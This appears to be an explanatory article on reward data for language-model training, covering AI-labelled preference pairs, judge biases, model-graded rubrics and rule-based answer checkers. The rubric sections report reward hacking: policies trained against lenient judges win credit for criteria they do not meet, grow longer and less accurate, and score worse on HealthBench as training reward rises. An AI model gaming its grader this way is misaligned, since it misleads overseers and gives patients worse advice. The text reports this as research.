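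The labels in Code-Preference-Pairs, a dataset of about 55,000 pairs, come from how the pairs were made. The rejected program is a copy of the chosen one with bugs inserted, and the chosen program also has explanatory comments. Djuhera and colleagues found that in some pairs the programs differ only in their comments. When they trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B on this dataset, its score rose from 57.9% to 70.7% on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, but fell from 55.0% to 45.1% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

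### The 2023 comparison with human labels

Lee and colleagues tested whether AI labels could replace human ones throughout training. They used OpenAI's Reddit summaries for summarization and Anthropic's HH-RLHF for helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. For each of the three tasks, they trained one reward model on the original human labels and another on labels from Google's PaLM 2 Large. They then used each reward model to train a policy that started from the much smaller PaLM 2 Extra-Small, and people judged the results.

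| Measure, as judged by people | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the starting model's | 63% | 64% |
| Replies rated harmless (starting model: 64%) | 88% | 76% |

The differences in the first two rows are not statistically significant, and evaluators had no clear preference when they compared the two policies directly. The advantage on harmlessness is harder to interpret because the HH-RLHF labels are a weak baseline. Crowdworkers and Anthropic's researchers often disagreed on them.

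The judge did not have to be larger than the policy. With PaLM 2 Extra-Small as the judge, evaluators preferred the trained policy's summaries to the starting model's 68% of the time. The figure was 74% when the same model scored responses directly during training, instead of providing labels to train a reward model. This difference may arise because a reward model learns from responses that the policy wrote at the start, and becomes less reliable as the policy changes. Combining human and AI labels gave no improvement over human labels alone, although the experiments covered only some ways of combining them.

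### UltraFeedback, Nectar and their successors

Two datasets from 2023 made AI labels common in open research. For UltraFeedback, GPT-4 scored responses from 17 models to more than 60,000 prompts, rating their instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. For Nectar, researchers at Berkeley had GPT-4 rank seven responses to each of about 183,000 prompts, which yields about 3.8 million pairs.

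Both datasets rely on an old judge model and old responses. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested Starling-RM-34B, a reward model the Berkeley team trained on Nectar, on seven benchmarks. It averaged 64.2, while their own 0.6-billion-parameter model, trained on newly filtered data, averaged 70.9.

Some larger collections include UltraFeedback. TuluDPO, the preference data for Tülu 3, combines it with other sources for a total of 272,898 pairs. Much recent work filters or relabels such collections because they contain many usable pairs but also some doubtful ones.

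### Checking the order of existing pairs

In November 2025, Djuhera and colleagues used a reward model called FsfairX to score both responses in every pair in five open preference datasets. In TuluDPO, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2 and ORPO (a mixture of about 44,000 pairs), the chosen response scored higher in only 70–80% of pairs. The share was higher in Code-Preference-Pairs, probably because a bug is easier to recognise than a slightly less helpful answer.

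This does not mean that 20–30% of the labels are wrong. A checker that errs on a quarter of pairs would agree with a flawless dataset only 75% of the time, and FsfairX may err more often. In tests by Liu and colleagues, it agreed with people on 63% of comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous models. FsfairX was also trained on UltraFeedback, so it is not an independent check of that dataset.

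A better test is whether removing the disputed pairs improves a model. Djuhera and colleagues built UltraMix from all five datasets. They kept pairs whose prompts Llama 3.3 70B rated as clear, and removed pairs where FsfairX scored the rejected response higher or the chosen response had a low score. Models trained on the first version, which had 170,000 pairs, did worse on coding and instruction following than models trained on TuluDPO, so they added 17,000 mathematics and coding pairs, then 3,000 on information seeking and reasoning.

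The final UltraMix dataset, with 190,000 pairs, is 30% smaller than TuluDPO but gave better results. After DPO training, a Llama model averaged 56.0 on 14 benchmarks with UltraMix and 54.0 with TuluDPO, while a Qwen model averaged 62.1 and 59.6. UltraMix also gave the highest average on six other models. Part of the Llama gain came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark that had supplied some of UltraFeedback's prompts. Excluding TruthfulQA reduces the gain from 2.1 points to 1.7.

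Without the order check, the mixture did worse than TuluDPO on both models, but a mixture filtered only by the order check did not beat TuluDPO either. On HelpSteer3, removing the contradicted pairs raised the average by 0.7 points for Llama and 0.4 for Qwen. Keeping only the pairs with the widest score gaps lowered it by 1.1 points for Llama and 0.7 for Qwen, though this filter also removed more of the data.

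### Skywork-Reward-V2

Liu and colleagues at the Chinese company Skywork AI combined human and AI labelling on a larger scale, gathering 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. People took part in the first stage, which covered about 1 million pairs, and AI models and reward models handled the rest.

In the first stage, AI models noted each response pair's type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, and what a user would want, and wrote a guideline for judging that pair. Annotators checked these notes and chose the better response. They could use search engines and leading AI models but were not allowed to leave the decision entirely to an AI model. They had to search the web when checking facts, and for code they had an AI model run the program. The team discarded pairs when annotators could not tell which response was better.

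The stage ran in eight rounds. In each round, the team trained a reward model on AI-labelled pairs and tested it on the human-labelled ones. For every pair the model got wrong, the system fetched up to eight similar pairs from the unlabelled pool. For a pair the model got right with confidence p, the system fetched 8(1 − p) pairs, rounded up, so p = 0.95 brought in only one. Several AI models then labelled the new pairs, with similar human-labelled examples in their prompts.

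Fewer than 20 annotators, including some of the researchers, produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months. That comes to roughly 100,000 labels, a tiny share of the final dataset.

The second stage used two reward models, the best one from the first stage and a "gold" one trained only on human-checked pairs. AI judges reviewed a pair again unless the best model agreed, even narrowly, with its existing label. A label also had to agree with the gold model to stay in the dataset. The whole pipeline kept 26 million pairs and discarded 14 million.

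People who checked a sample agreed with 86% of the labels that the two models kept and with 92% of the labels that the models marked for reversal. When the team added reversed pairs from the discarded pool to the training data for an experimental reward model, the model's average score on seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6.

To separate the effects of data quality and quantity, the team ran further tests on an early version of the dataset with 16 million pairs. Adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not improve the initial reward model, but 290,000 filtered pairs were enough for a model with 8 billion parameters to outperform the best earlier open one, which had 70 billion. Adding more filtered data also improved results. The table gives average benchmark scores at the start and end of the first stage.

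| Training data | Start | After round 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels, no filtering | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by AI models without human guidance | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| The same, plus reversed pairs | 73.0 | 83.0 |

In another test, most of the benefit of human annotation came from people working with guidelines and tools. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the reward model by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when they also had the AI-written notes, and 3.2 points when they had search and AI assistants as well. In a similar test, filtering by AI models alone gained 0.1 points, only slightly less than the unaided annotators.

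The improvement carried over to reinforcement learning. A Llama 3.1 8B model averaged 33.2 on four chat benchmarks after supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning with an older Skywork reward model lowered the average to 31.6, while using the new 8-billion-parameter one raised it to 40.9. These benchmarks also rely on AI judges, so agreement with people is a useful second check. On a private set of human preferences, the new reward model agreed with people 81% of the time, compared with 74% for GPT-4o.

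### Position, length and style

AI judges have biases that push many labels in the same direction. Position bias is the easiest to remove, because the developer controls the order of the responses and can swap it. Liu and colleagues randomized the order instead, which takes less compute. Position can still make individual labels wrong, but these errors favour good and bad responses equally often.

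Length bias is harder to remove than position bias because swapping the order of two responses doesn't change their lengths. Longer answers often contain more useful information, so a preference for length can be right on average and still reward padding. Human labels have this problem too. In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, training on either human or AI labels produced longer responses than the starting model's. After an adjustment for length, both trained models still beat the starting model on Reddit summaries and dialogue, but neither showed a meaningful improvement on SHP, the dataset based on Reddit votes.

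A judge may also prefer writing that resembles its own. UltraFeedback's scores could have this bias because GPT-4 rated responses from 17 models, including itself. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than human judges did, and Claude v1 gave its own a win rate about 25% higher. They considered their data too limited to establish that models favour themselves. Using judges from several developers, as Skywork did, reduces the effect of each model's own preferences but not of any preferences the models share.

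A reward model can learn to prefer polish over accuracy. RM-Bench tests reward models on responses that differ in small errors, and in its difficult version the wrong response has the more attractive style. INF-ORM, a 70-billion-parameter reward model, picked the correct response 80% of the time when the styles matched and 54% of the time in the difficult version. An earlier Skywork model scored 42% on the difficult version, worse than guessing, while a newer 8-billion-parameter one scored 86.5%. The earlier model was trained on both human and AI labels, so AI labels may not be the only cause of the preference for style.

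### Noise and bias

According to a common rule of thumb, human labels are noisy but less biased, while AI labels are consistent but more biased. The difference matters because averaging removes only noise. Suppose each judge's score equals the true value plus a shared bias b and an independent random error with variance σ². The expected squared error of the average of n scores is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar{s}-s^{*})^2\big]=b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

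where s* is the true value. More scores shrink the second term but leave the first unchanged.

Majority votes behave the same way. Suppose annotators each err at random on 25% of pairs, while an AI judge errs on 5% of ordinary pairs but picks the longer response 90% of the time on the 15% of pairs where the longer one is worse. If the judge's repeated answers are independent apart from this bias, the error rates are as follows.

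| Votes per pair | Annotators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 17.8% |
| 3 | 15.6% | 15.2% |
| 5 | 10.4% | 15.0% |
| 9 | 4.9% | 15.0% |

The AI judge performs better with one vote than with five, because repeated voting corrects its occasional mistakes but makes its mistakes related to response length almost certain.

Collecting more pairs has a similar effect to collecting more votes. If a share e of labels is flipped at random, a true preference probability p appears in the data as

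$$p'=\tfrac12+(1-2e)\left(p-\tfrac12\right)$$

If an AI labeller flips each preference label at random with probability e = 25%, a 90–10 preference becomes 70–30 in the data. The gap is halved, but most labels still favour the same response, so a reward model can learn the right order from enough data. If the errors instead consistently favour long responses, more data makes the reward model learn that bias more precisely.

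Skywork's results partly support this. With filtering by AI models alone, the average score levelled off at about 74, while human guidance raised it to 79 without the reversed pairs. Liu and colleagues also relabelled their human-checked pairs in several ways. Unaided AI models agreed with 75% of the original labels on objective questions and 63% on subjective ones, while people without AI tools agreed with 81% and 76%. However, the original annotators had worked with AI-written guidelines, so these figures partly measure how well each method reproduces Skywork's own procedure.

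Human labels may not be less biased than AI labels. Liu and colleagues trained the same kind of reward model on each of about 40 open datasets. The two models trained on votes from Chatbot Arena scored 55.6 and 58.4 on RM-Bench. The model trained on UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labeled, scored 71.8, and the one trained on HelpSteer3, which people labeled under close supervision, scored 70.4. The datasets also differ in size and prompts, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the labels. But it suggests that people voting quickly can reward style at least as much as an AI judge does, and that how carefully a label is made may matter more than whether a person or a model made it.

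The rule also depends on the type of question and on how recent the AI judge is. Skywork tested a panel of all its AI judges, including newer models with web search. On a benchmark of questions with correct answers, the panel scored 89.6 and the best Skywork reward model scored 87.2. On human votes from Chatbot Arena, the panel scored 75.7 and the reward model scored 79.8. The team lacked the resources to repeat its large-scale AI-only filtering with the newest reasoning models, so the plateau at 74 may partly reflect the limits of older judges.

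## Rubrics graded by a model

Much valuable work, such as medical advice, legal memos and research plans, has neither a single correct answer nor a test that a computer can run. People and AI models can still compare two responses, but a preference label does not record what made one better. A developer who wants a safe dose to count for more than a friendly tone has to rely on annotators to weigh the two that way. A rubric lets the developer write these priorities down.

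Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give each criterion in a prompt's rubric a weight w. For each one, the judge model returns a verdict c, which is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if not. Criteria with positive weights describe merits, and those with negative weights describe faults. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine the verdicts into a reward between 0 and 1:

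$$R=\frac{\sum_{w_j>0} w_j\,c_j+\sum_{w_j<0}|w_j|\,(1-c_j)}{\sum_j |w_j|}$$

A response earns the weight of every merit it has and every fault it avoids.

Unlike a preference label, a rubric scores a response without comparing it to another, and the verdicts show which criteria earned points. A computer can execute a test suite, but a judge has to interpret a rubric, and another judge may read it differently. Rubrics can also supplement an answer key. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work that uses them to penalise spurious reasoning steps in mathematics, which a check of the final answer would miss.

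### Scoring a medical answer

RaR-Medicine, a dataset that Gunjal and colleagues released, includes a question about a 65 kg man with severe metabolic acidosis (too much acid in the blood) and a base deficit of 40 mEq/L. The task is to determine how much sodium bicarbonate he should receive in the first four hours. In the reference answer, the full requirement is 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 mEq, but the recommended initial dose is only about 150 mEq because rapid correction is risky.

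Suppose Response A does the calculation and recommends giving all 780 mEq within four hours, but includes no warning. Response B skips the calculation, but recommends 150 mEq and explains why a partial dose is safer. The table applies four of the dataset's seven criteria, slightly reworded.

| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculates the requirement with the formula | 5 | Met | Not met |
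| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 | Not met | Met |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 4 | Not met | Met |
| Fails to mention the risks of overcorrection | −1 | Met | Not met |
| Reward | | 5/15 = 0.33 | 10/15 = 0.67 |

Response A recommends about five times the reference dose but still earns a third of the points, because the rubric gives the arithmetic as much weight as the dose. If the other rollouts in its group scored lower, GRPO would make Response A more likely.

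Some developers subtract points for faults and divide by the positive points alone, which gives 4/14 = 0.29 and 9/14 = 0.64. For any one prompt, this only shifts and rescales the rewards, so GRPO calculates the same advantages. Developers can also give the judge the whole rubric and ask for a single rating from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results this way, but the rating does not show which criteria earned the points.

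### Who writes the criteria

Much of this research uses HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI published in 2025. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it. Physicians wrote about 48,000 criteria, most of them each written for one conversation, while 34 "consensus" criteria apply to multiple conversations. GPT-4.1 grades each response on one criterion at a time.

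OpenAI checked this judge against 60,896 physician verdicts on the consensus criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1 reached a macro-F1 of 0.709, agreeing with the physicians about as closely as they agreed with one another. F1 combines the share of a judge's "met" verdicts that are right with the share of met criteria that it finds. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". Physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, so a judge that marked every criterion as met would agree with them 77% of the time but have a macro-F1 of about 0.44.

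*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the check on 3,000 responses and obtained 0.707. Neither check covers criteria written for a single conversation, which made up 85% of those the same study used to grade Google's AI Overviews.

Physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Borgohain and Mariathas found that little of this was due to some physicians being stricter than others. Missing context or ambiguous wording multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 2.5, while real medical uncertainty had no effect. Clearer prompts might therefore reduce disagreement, though these problems explain only about 3% of the variation.

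Other validations have reported different scores for agreement between model judges and physicians. On 52 English cases in *JHealthBench-L* (2026), the judges scored about 0.67, compared with 0.73 between physicians. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), which covers Chinese medical cases, the judge scored 0.84 and 0.81 against two groups of physicians.

Experts have also written rubrics for other fields. *Rubricon* (2026) uses PRBench for finance and law, ProfBench for finance, consulting and physics, and ACE for everyday consumer tasks. Because expert time is expensive, the large open collections for training use models to write the criteria.

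| Dataset | Year | Who wrote the criteria | Prompts | Criteria per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 2025 | Physicians | 5,000 | about 10 |
| RaR-Medicine | 2025 | GPT-4o, given reference answers | 20,166 | 7.5 |
| RaR-Science | 2025 | o3-mini, given reference answers | 20,625 | 7.5 |
| RubricHub | 2026 | Several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro | about 110,000 | over 30 in writing and medicine |

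*RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-stage process for writing rubrics. First, models draft criteria while looking at a sample response, which keeps the criteria from being generic. The second step merges the drafts from different models into one list. Finally, a model studies two high-scoring responses and adds harder criteria that separate excellent answers from exceptional ones. When the team rewrote the rubrics for RaR's medical questions this way, the trained model's HealthBench score rose from 47.7 to 62.1.

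A reference answer also helps the model that writes the rubric. Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with different kinds of reward on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others.

| Reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating from 1 to 10, no rubric | 23.9% |
| The same, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, with a reference answer | 35.9% |
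| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |

Rubrics written without a reference answer were hardly better than plain ratings made with a reference answer. The model that writes the rubrics also matters. In another test without reference answers, rubrics written by GPT-4o led to a score of 34.2%, compared with 32.4% for those written by o3-mini.

In the paper's main comparisons, GPT-4o-mini judged responses in both training and evaluation, so a policy that learned to exploit the judge's errors could also have scored well on the test. This is less of a concern for the gains on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

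### When the verdict is wrong

A rubric reward can fail because the judge gets a verdict wrong, for instance by crediting Response A with explaining the partial dose when it only advises "caution". It can also fail when every verdict is right but the criteria miss something important. If Response B added a hundredfold overdose of another drug, none of the four criteria would cover it, so the reward would stay at 0.67 even with a better judge.

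Mahmoud and colleagues measured the percentage of verdicts that were wrong on responses to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts from RubricHub. They counted a verdict as wrong if it differed from the majority vote of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

| Judge | Medical, wrongly credited | Medical, wrongly refused | Science, wrongly credited | Science, wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
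| GPT-5 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8 | 3.2 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3 | 6.8 | 19.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1 | 1.0 | 31.0 | 1.5 |

Gupta and Joshi conclude from such results that rubric judges err mostly by accepting criteria that a response does not meet. These false positives do outnumber false negatives, but the false positive rate is not always the higher of the two. Before training, the policy met roughly 30% of the medical criteria. At that level, GPT-4o-mini's false positive rate would be about 15% and its false negative rate about 23%. Even so, about 31% of the criteria it marked as met would actually be unmet.

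A grader's score also depends on whose judgments it is compared with. Against human medical experts, GPT-4o-mini had a macro-F1 of 0.76 and GPT-OSS-120B had 0.80, a smaller gap than against the panel. In *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese online consultations, GPT-5 agreed with physicians less on positive criteria than on negative ones, apparently because the physicians gave credit more readily.

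Judges do much worse on difficult criteria. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes 1,452 verdicts on which four AI judges had repeatedly disagreed. On these, 12 judges scored between 55.65% and 84.81% in balanced accuracy, which is the average of their accuracy on met and unmet criteria. Guessing would score 50%. GPT-4o scored 56% on this subset and 84% on an easier one. The low scores don't represent typical accuracy, because the team selected these cases for disagreement. The top score, from OpenAI's o3, is partly circular because o3 helped set the labels. People agreed with 85% of a sample of labels from both subsets.

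To see what such errors do during training, Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Every 25 steps, they calculated the share, by weight, of newly credited criteria that all three panel models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. They ran each setting only once, but the rise in medicine also appeared with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters.

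The medical policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at 0.293 on HealthBench after 200 steps and fell to 0.277 by step 450, although its training reward kept rising. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 and stayed close to that level.

The wrong credits fell into three groups of similar size. In 36% of cases, the response met only part of a criterion, such as one of two required facts. In 35%, the judge credited something the response had not stated, and in 29% it accepted a related claim or a mention of the general topic. Both judges made these errors in nearly the same proportions, though GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. Splitting compound criteria into separate items should therefore reduce errors by either judge, but only those in the first group.

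### When the criteria miss what matters

Mahmoud and colleagues also had the three panel models compare responses from the trained and untrained policies, with and without the rubric. For the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when it did not. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

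The rubrics' design is a likely explanation. About 90% of their weight rewards including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a formatting feature. Only 9% depends on avoiding faults or on the judge checking that a claim is true. A rubric writer can list what an answer should contain, but not every false or irrelevant statement that a policy might add. During training, the policy went from meeting 27.6% of the presence criteria to meeting 42.5%, while its share of the other criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its responses became 2.8 times as long.

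The panel's overall rating fell by 0.95 points with the better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, compared with 2.26 with GPT-4o-mini. The size of the remaining loss depends partly on how the panel weighed length against coverage. Its instructions were to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer, which puts the longer responses at a disadvantage if they contain more errors.

HealthBench has a similar imbalance, with 76% of its weight on criteria that reward including something. In *RubricHub*, a trained Qwen3-14B scored 69.3 on HealthBench, compared with 67.2 for GPT-5. Because the training rubrics also mainly reward including things, the score alone does not show that the smaller model gives better medical advice.

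Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, tested the criteria more directly. They took medical answers written by o3 and had another model insert a single error into each, such as a wrong dose, a missed contraindication or an invented study. Clinical reviewers checked a sample and concluded in about 80% of their reviews that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. On HealthBench and two other medical benchmarks, the original and altered answers often received the same score. In one example, a hundredfold dosing error did not change the score.

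Rubrics detected errors best when a criterion named the fact to check. In a separate test on pairs of correct and false answers, Farrow and colleagues removed such criteria from model-written rubrics. Among the hardest pairs, the share with tied scores rose from 3.6% to 39%.

Adding generic negative criteria to a rubric may not help. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, the HealthBench score was 37.2% with or without them, though that benchmark may not register the benefit because it mostly rewards answers for what they include. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) instead proposes having a model merge 20 to 30 narrow criteria into two to five broader ones. Farrow and colleagues had some success with criteria aimed at known types of error, but someone has to anticipate each type. Checking claims against retrieved documents caught some errors that the rubrics missed, although both methods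 also flagged some of the original answers.

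## Answer keys for questions with one correct answer

A program can grade answers to mathematics and science questions that have a single correct answer by comparing the policy's final answer with an answer key, without annotators or a rubric. This comparison takes little enough compute to run on every rollout. Its accuracy depends on whether the key is right and whether the program recognises a correct answer in the form the policy uses.

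### From archives to training questions

Most questions come from contests, school examinations and online forums, and much of this material is unusable. *Leveraging Online Olympiad-Level Math Problems for LLMs Training and Contamination-Resistant Evaluation* (2025) describes a collection for supervised fine-tuning that began with 1,076,712 forum topics, of which only 478,337 contained a mathematics question. The team took each question from the first post and looked for solutions in the replies, so a user's mistake could end up in the data. Scanning also causes errors, and *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) reports that data collected from the web with text recognition software can contain wrong questions or answers.

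A proof has no final answer to compare with a key, so developers usually drop proof problems or turn them into questions with a final answer. *RIMO* (2025), a benchmark of 335 olympiad problems, gives the example of turning a proof that several circles meet at a point into a question about how many points they share. The new question is easy to grade, but a policy can guess "one" without proving anything.

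Multiple-choice questions make guessing even easier. A policy that picks at random among five options is right 20% of the time, so about 83% of groups of 8 rollouts will contain at least one correct guess for GRPO to reinforce. *SBSC* (2025) removed the options from the American contest questions in its evaluation set and reworded questions where necessary so that the answer was a whole number.

*DAPO* also converts training answers to whole numbers. If the original answer has the form (a + √b)/c, a language model rewrites the question to ask for a + b + c. An answer of (1 + √5)/2 becomes 8. The conversion makes grading simple but loses information, since the wrong answer (2 + √3)/3 also gives 8. The question must also specify the form of the expression, because (2 + √20)/4 is the same number as (1 + √5)/2 but gives 26.

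The next step is to remove duplicates and questions that overlap with benchmarks. *Klear-Reasoner* deletes exact copies and filters out questions with shared runs of nine words or tokens. This filter would miss a thorough paraphrase.

Developers then filter questions by pass rate, but they disagree about whether to keep those a model never solves. *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025) removes questions that a 30-billion-parameter model fails in all eight attempts, because they may be flawed, too complex or hard to verify. It then removes questions that a smaller model always or never solves. *ReDiPPO* (2026) removes only the questions that the policy always solves and keeps those it never solves.

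A measured pass rate also depends on the checker. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models with 8 rollouts per question. Early in training, a rule-based checker found no correct rollout for about 50% of the questions, while two larger language models used as checkers found none for only 35%. A filter based on the rule-based checker would therefore have wrongly discarded about 30% of the questions it treated as unsolvable, and left the dataset with a larger share of answers that are easy to check.

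### The main collections

GSM8K and MATH, both from 2021, supplied many of the early training questions. GSM8K's answers are plain numbers, while many answers in MATH are expressions, which are harder to compare with an answer key. Researchers often test on MATH-500, a subset of 500 MATH problems.

Collections built since 2025 are mostly larger than earlier ones, and many of them reuse the same questions. DeepScaleR gathers many problems with numerical answers from contests such as AIME. *Klear-Reasoner* draws on DeepScaleR, Skywork-OR1 and two other collections. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) introduced Guru, which takes its mathematics from DeepScaleR, Skywork-OR1 and *DAPO*. Guru also covers code, science, logic, tables and simulation. In the simulation questions, the model predicts a program's inputs or outputs without running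 it. Filtering cut Guru's simulation source from 227,000 items to 12,100, and a difficulty filter then cut it to 3,700.

| Collection | Year | Size | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO-Math-17K | 2025 | 17,000 questions | Whole-number answers only |
| Big-Math-RL-Verified | 2025 | over 250,000 questions | Includes pass rates from 64 attempts by Llama 3.1 8B |
| Guru | 2025 | about 92,000 items in six domains | Filtered by difficulty |
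| *Klear-Reasoner* | 2025 | 88,000 mathematics questions | Exact copies and benchmark overlaps removed |
| *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* | 2025 | about 51,800 mathematics questions | Two pass-rate filters |
| *ReDiPPO* | 2026 | DAPO-Math-17K plus 40,188 questions from DeepMath-103K | Whole-number answers; questions always solved removed |

These sizes can't be added together because the collections overlap, and an error in one answer key can spread to several of them.

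Science questions are harder to turn into training data because their answers vary more in form. Guru takes most of its science questions from WebInstruct-Verified, a collection drawn from the web and refined by language models, and uses a 1.5-billion-parameter model to check the answers. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) replaces this source with multiple-choice questions, which avoids errors from that model but allows guessing. *Ring-lite* (2025) describes a private set of difficult questions annotated by people. Its developers had first tried open and synthetic science data, but found the questions too easy and the answers too hard to verify.

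*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes the Principia Collection. Unlike *DAPO*, this collection includes answers that are hard to check and relies on a strong model to compare them with the key.

### How a checker compares two answers

A rule-based checker first extracts the final answer, usually from a box that the prompt asks for or from the text after a phrase such as "The answer is". It then normalises the answer, for instance by removing spaces and replacing different commands for the same fraction with one. Finally, it tests whether the result is equivalent to the key, which for whole-number answers can be a simple equality check.

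Each step can go wrong. Gupta and Joshi report that the choice of extraction method alone can change a model's score on MATH by up to 10 points. Even a full stop after the answer can matter in normalisation.

The equivalence test often has several steps. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) describes a checker that first looks for identical text, then compares numerical values, and finally uses the algebra program SymPy to test whether two expressions are equal. If the key is 1/2 and the policy outputs 0.5, the text comparison fails but the numerical one succeeds.

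Numerical comparison needs a tolerance for rounding. If the key is 600/7 and the policy answers 85.71, the answer is off by about 0.005%. Xin's checker allows errors of up to 0.01%, so it would accept this answer, but it would also accept 10,001 when the key is 10,000. In Xin's tests, the checker accepted every answer that was off by one when the key was 10,000 or more, and none when the key was smaller.

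Checking other answers takes more than arithmetic. If a question asks for all real values of k, the policy's answer "k < −5" agrees with the key (−∞, −5), but a typical parser treats the answer as a condition and the key as a set. Similarly, a checker can match 45° to π/4 only if it treats the answer as an angle.

A third difficulty arises when a question has more than one correct answer. For example, a question might ask for two prime numbers that differ by 2, with 3 and 5 as the key. If the policy answers 11 and 13, even a perfect equivalence test would reject this correct answer because it is not equivalent to the key.

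### How often rules reject correct answers

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three widely used rule-based checkers on a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model's answers to questions from four mathematics datasets and one general science dataset. They used GPT-4o to label whether each answer matched the key, and its labels closely matched those of two people on a sample of 1,000.

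In mathematics, the checkers had a precision of at least 0.99, meaning that at least 99% of the answers they accepted were correct. Their recall, the share of correct answers they accepted, was lower.

| Checker | MATH | Skywork-OR1 | Average of four mathematics sets | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Math-Verify (Hugging Face) | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.47 |

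The false negative rate (1 minus recall) averages 7% to 14% in mathematics and reaches 42% to 65% in science. Recall was also lower for stronger models, apparently because they solve complex questions whose answers are harder to match.

A checker's precision would be lower on questions that the policy rarely solves. For example, a checker might have a recall of 0.88 and a precision of 0.99 when the policy solves 80% of questions. At the same error rates, about two-thirds of its rewards would go to wrong answers if the policy solved only 2%.

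Xu and colleagues generated four answers to each question in Big-Math-RL-Verified and collected 226,000 correctly formatted answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. Two language models agreed that 87,000 of these, or 38.5%, were correct. The researchers reviewed 200 of those 87,000 by hand and found one that was wrong. The most common cause of the mistaken rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the key, followed by formatting and then notation.

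This figure is the share of rejections that were mistaken, although Xin and others cite it as a false negative rate. The collection has over 250,000 questions, so the team generated about a million answers. If the checker accepted nearly all the answers outside the 226,000, it rejected about 10% of correct answers, which is consistent with Huang and colleagues' results. The rate would be higher if many answers were left out of the 226,000 for lacking the required format.

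To find out which answer forms cause errors, Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers, 2,000 of them synthetic, in ways that could not change their meaning. Any rejection was therefore an error, so nobody had to judge the answers. The four configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Two configurations of Math-Verify, one reading LaTeX (a typesetting language for mathematics) and the other plain expressions, gave different results for 49.9% of the rewrites.

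The range comes partly from the scoring, because Xin tested each configuration only on forms it is meant to handle. The top scorer, which compares cleaned-up text, is not meant to handle sets or unreduced fractions, and it rejected every such rewrite. Counting those lowers its acceptance rate from 95.2% to about 87%, almost the same as the SymPy checker's. The SymPy checker never rejected a rewrite it could parse, but it crashed or returned no verdict on 12.7% of all rewrites. In training, a model would normally get no reward for an answer when the checker failed in this way.

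Changes to spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures in Math-Verify's LaTeX configuration, so most of these failures may be easy to fix. However, these changes also made up half of the rewrites, and a real policy may produce them less often.

### Why models accept wrong answers

A rule-based checker accepts an answer only if one of its tests finds a match, so it rejects a correct answer written in a form its programmers did not foresee. It accepts a wrong answer only if one of its rules is too loose, like the numerical tolerance in Xin's example. A model-based verifier instead estimates from the text whether two answers mean the same thing. This lets it recognise unfamiliar forms, but superficial features of the text can also affect its estimate.

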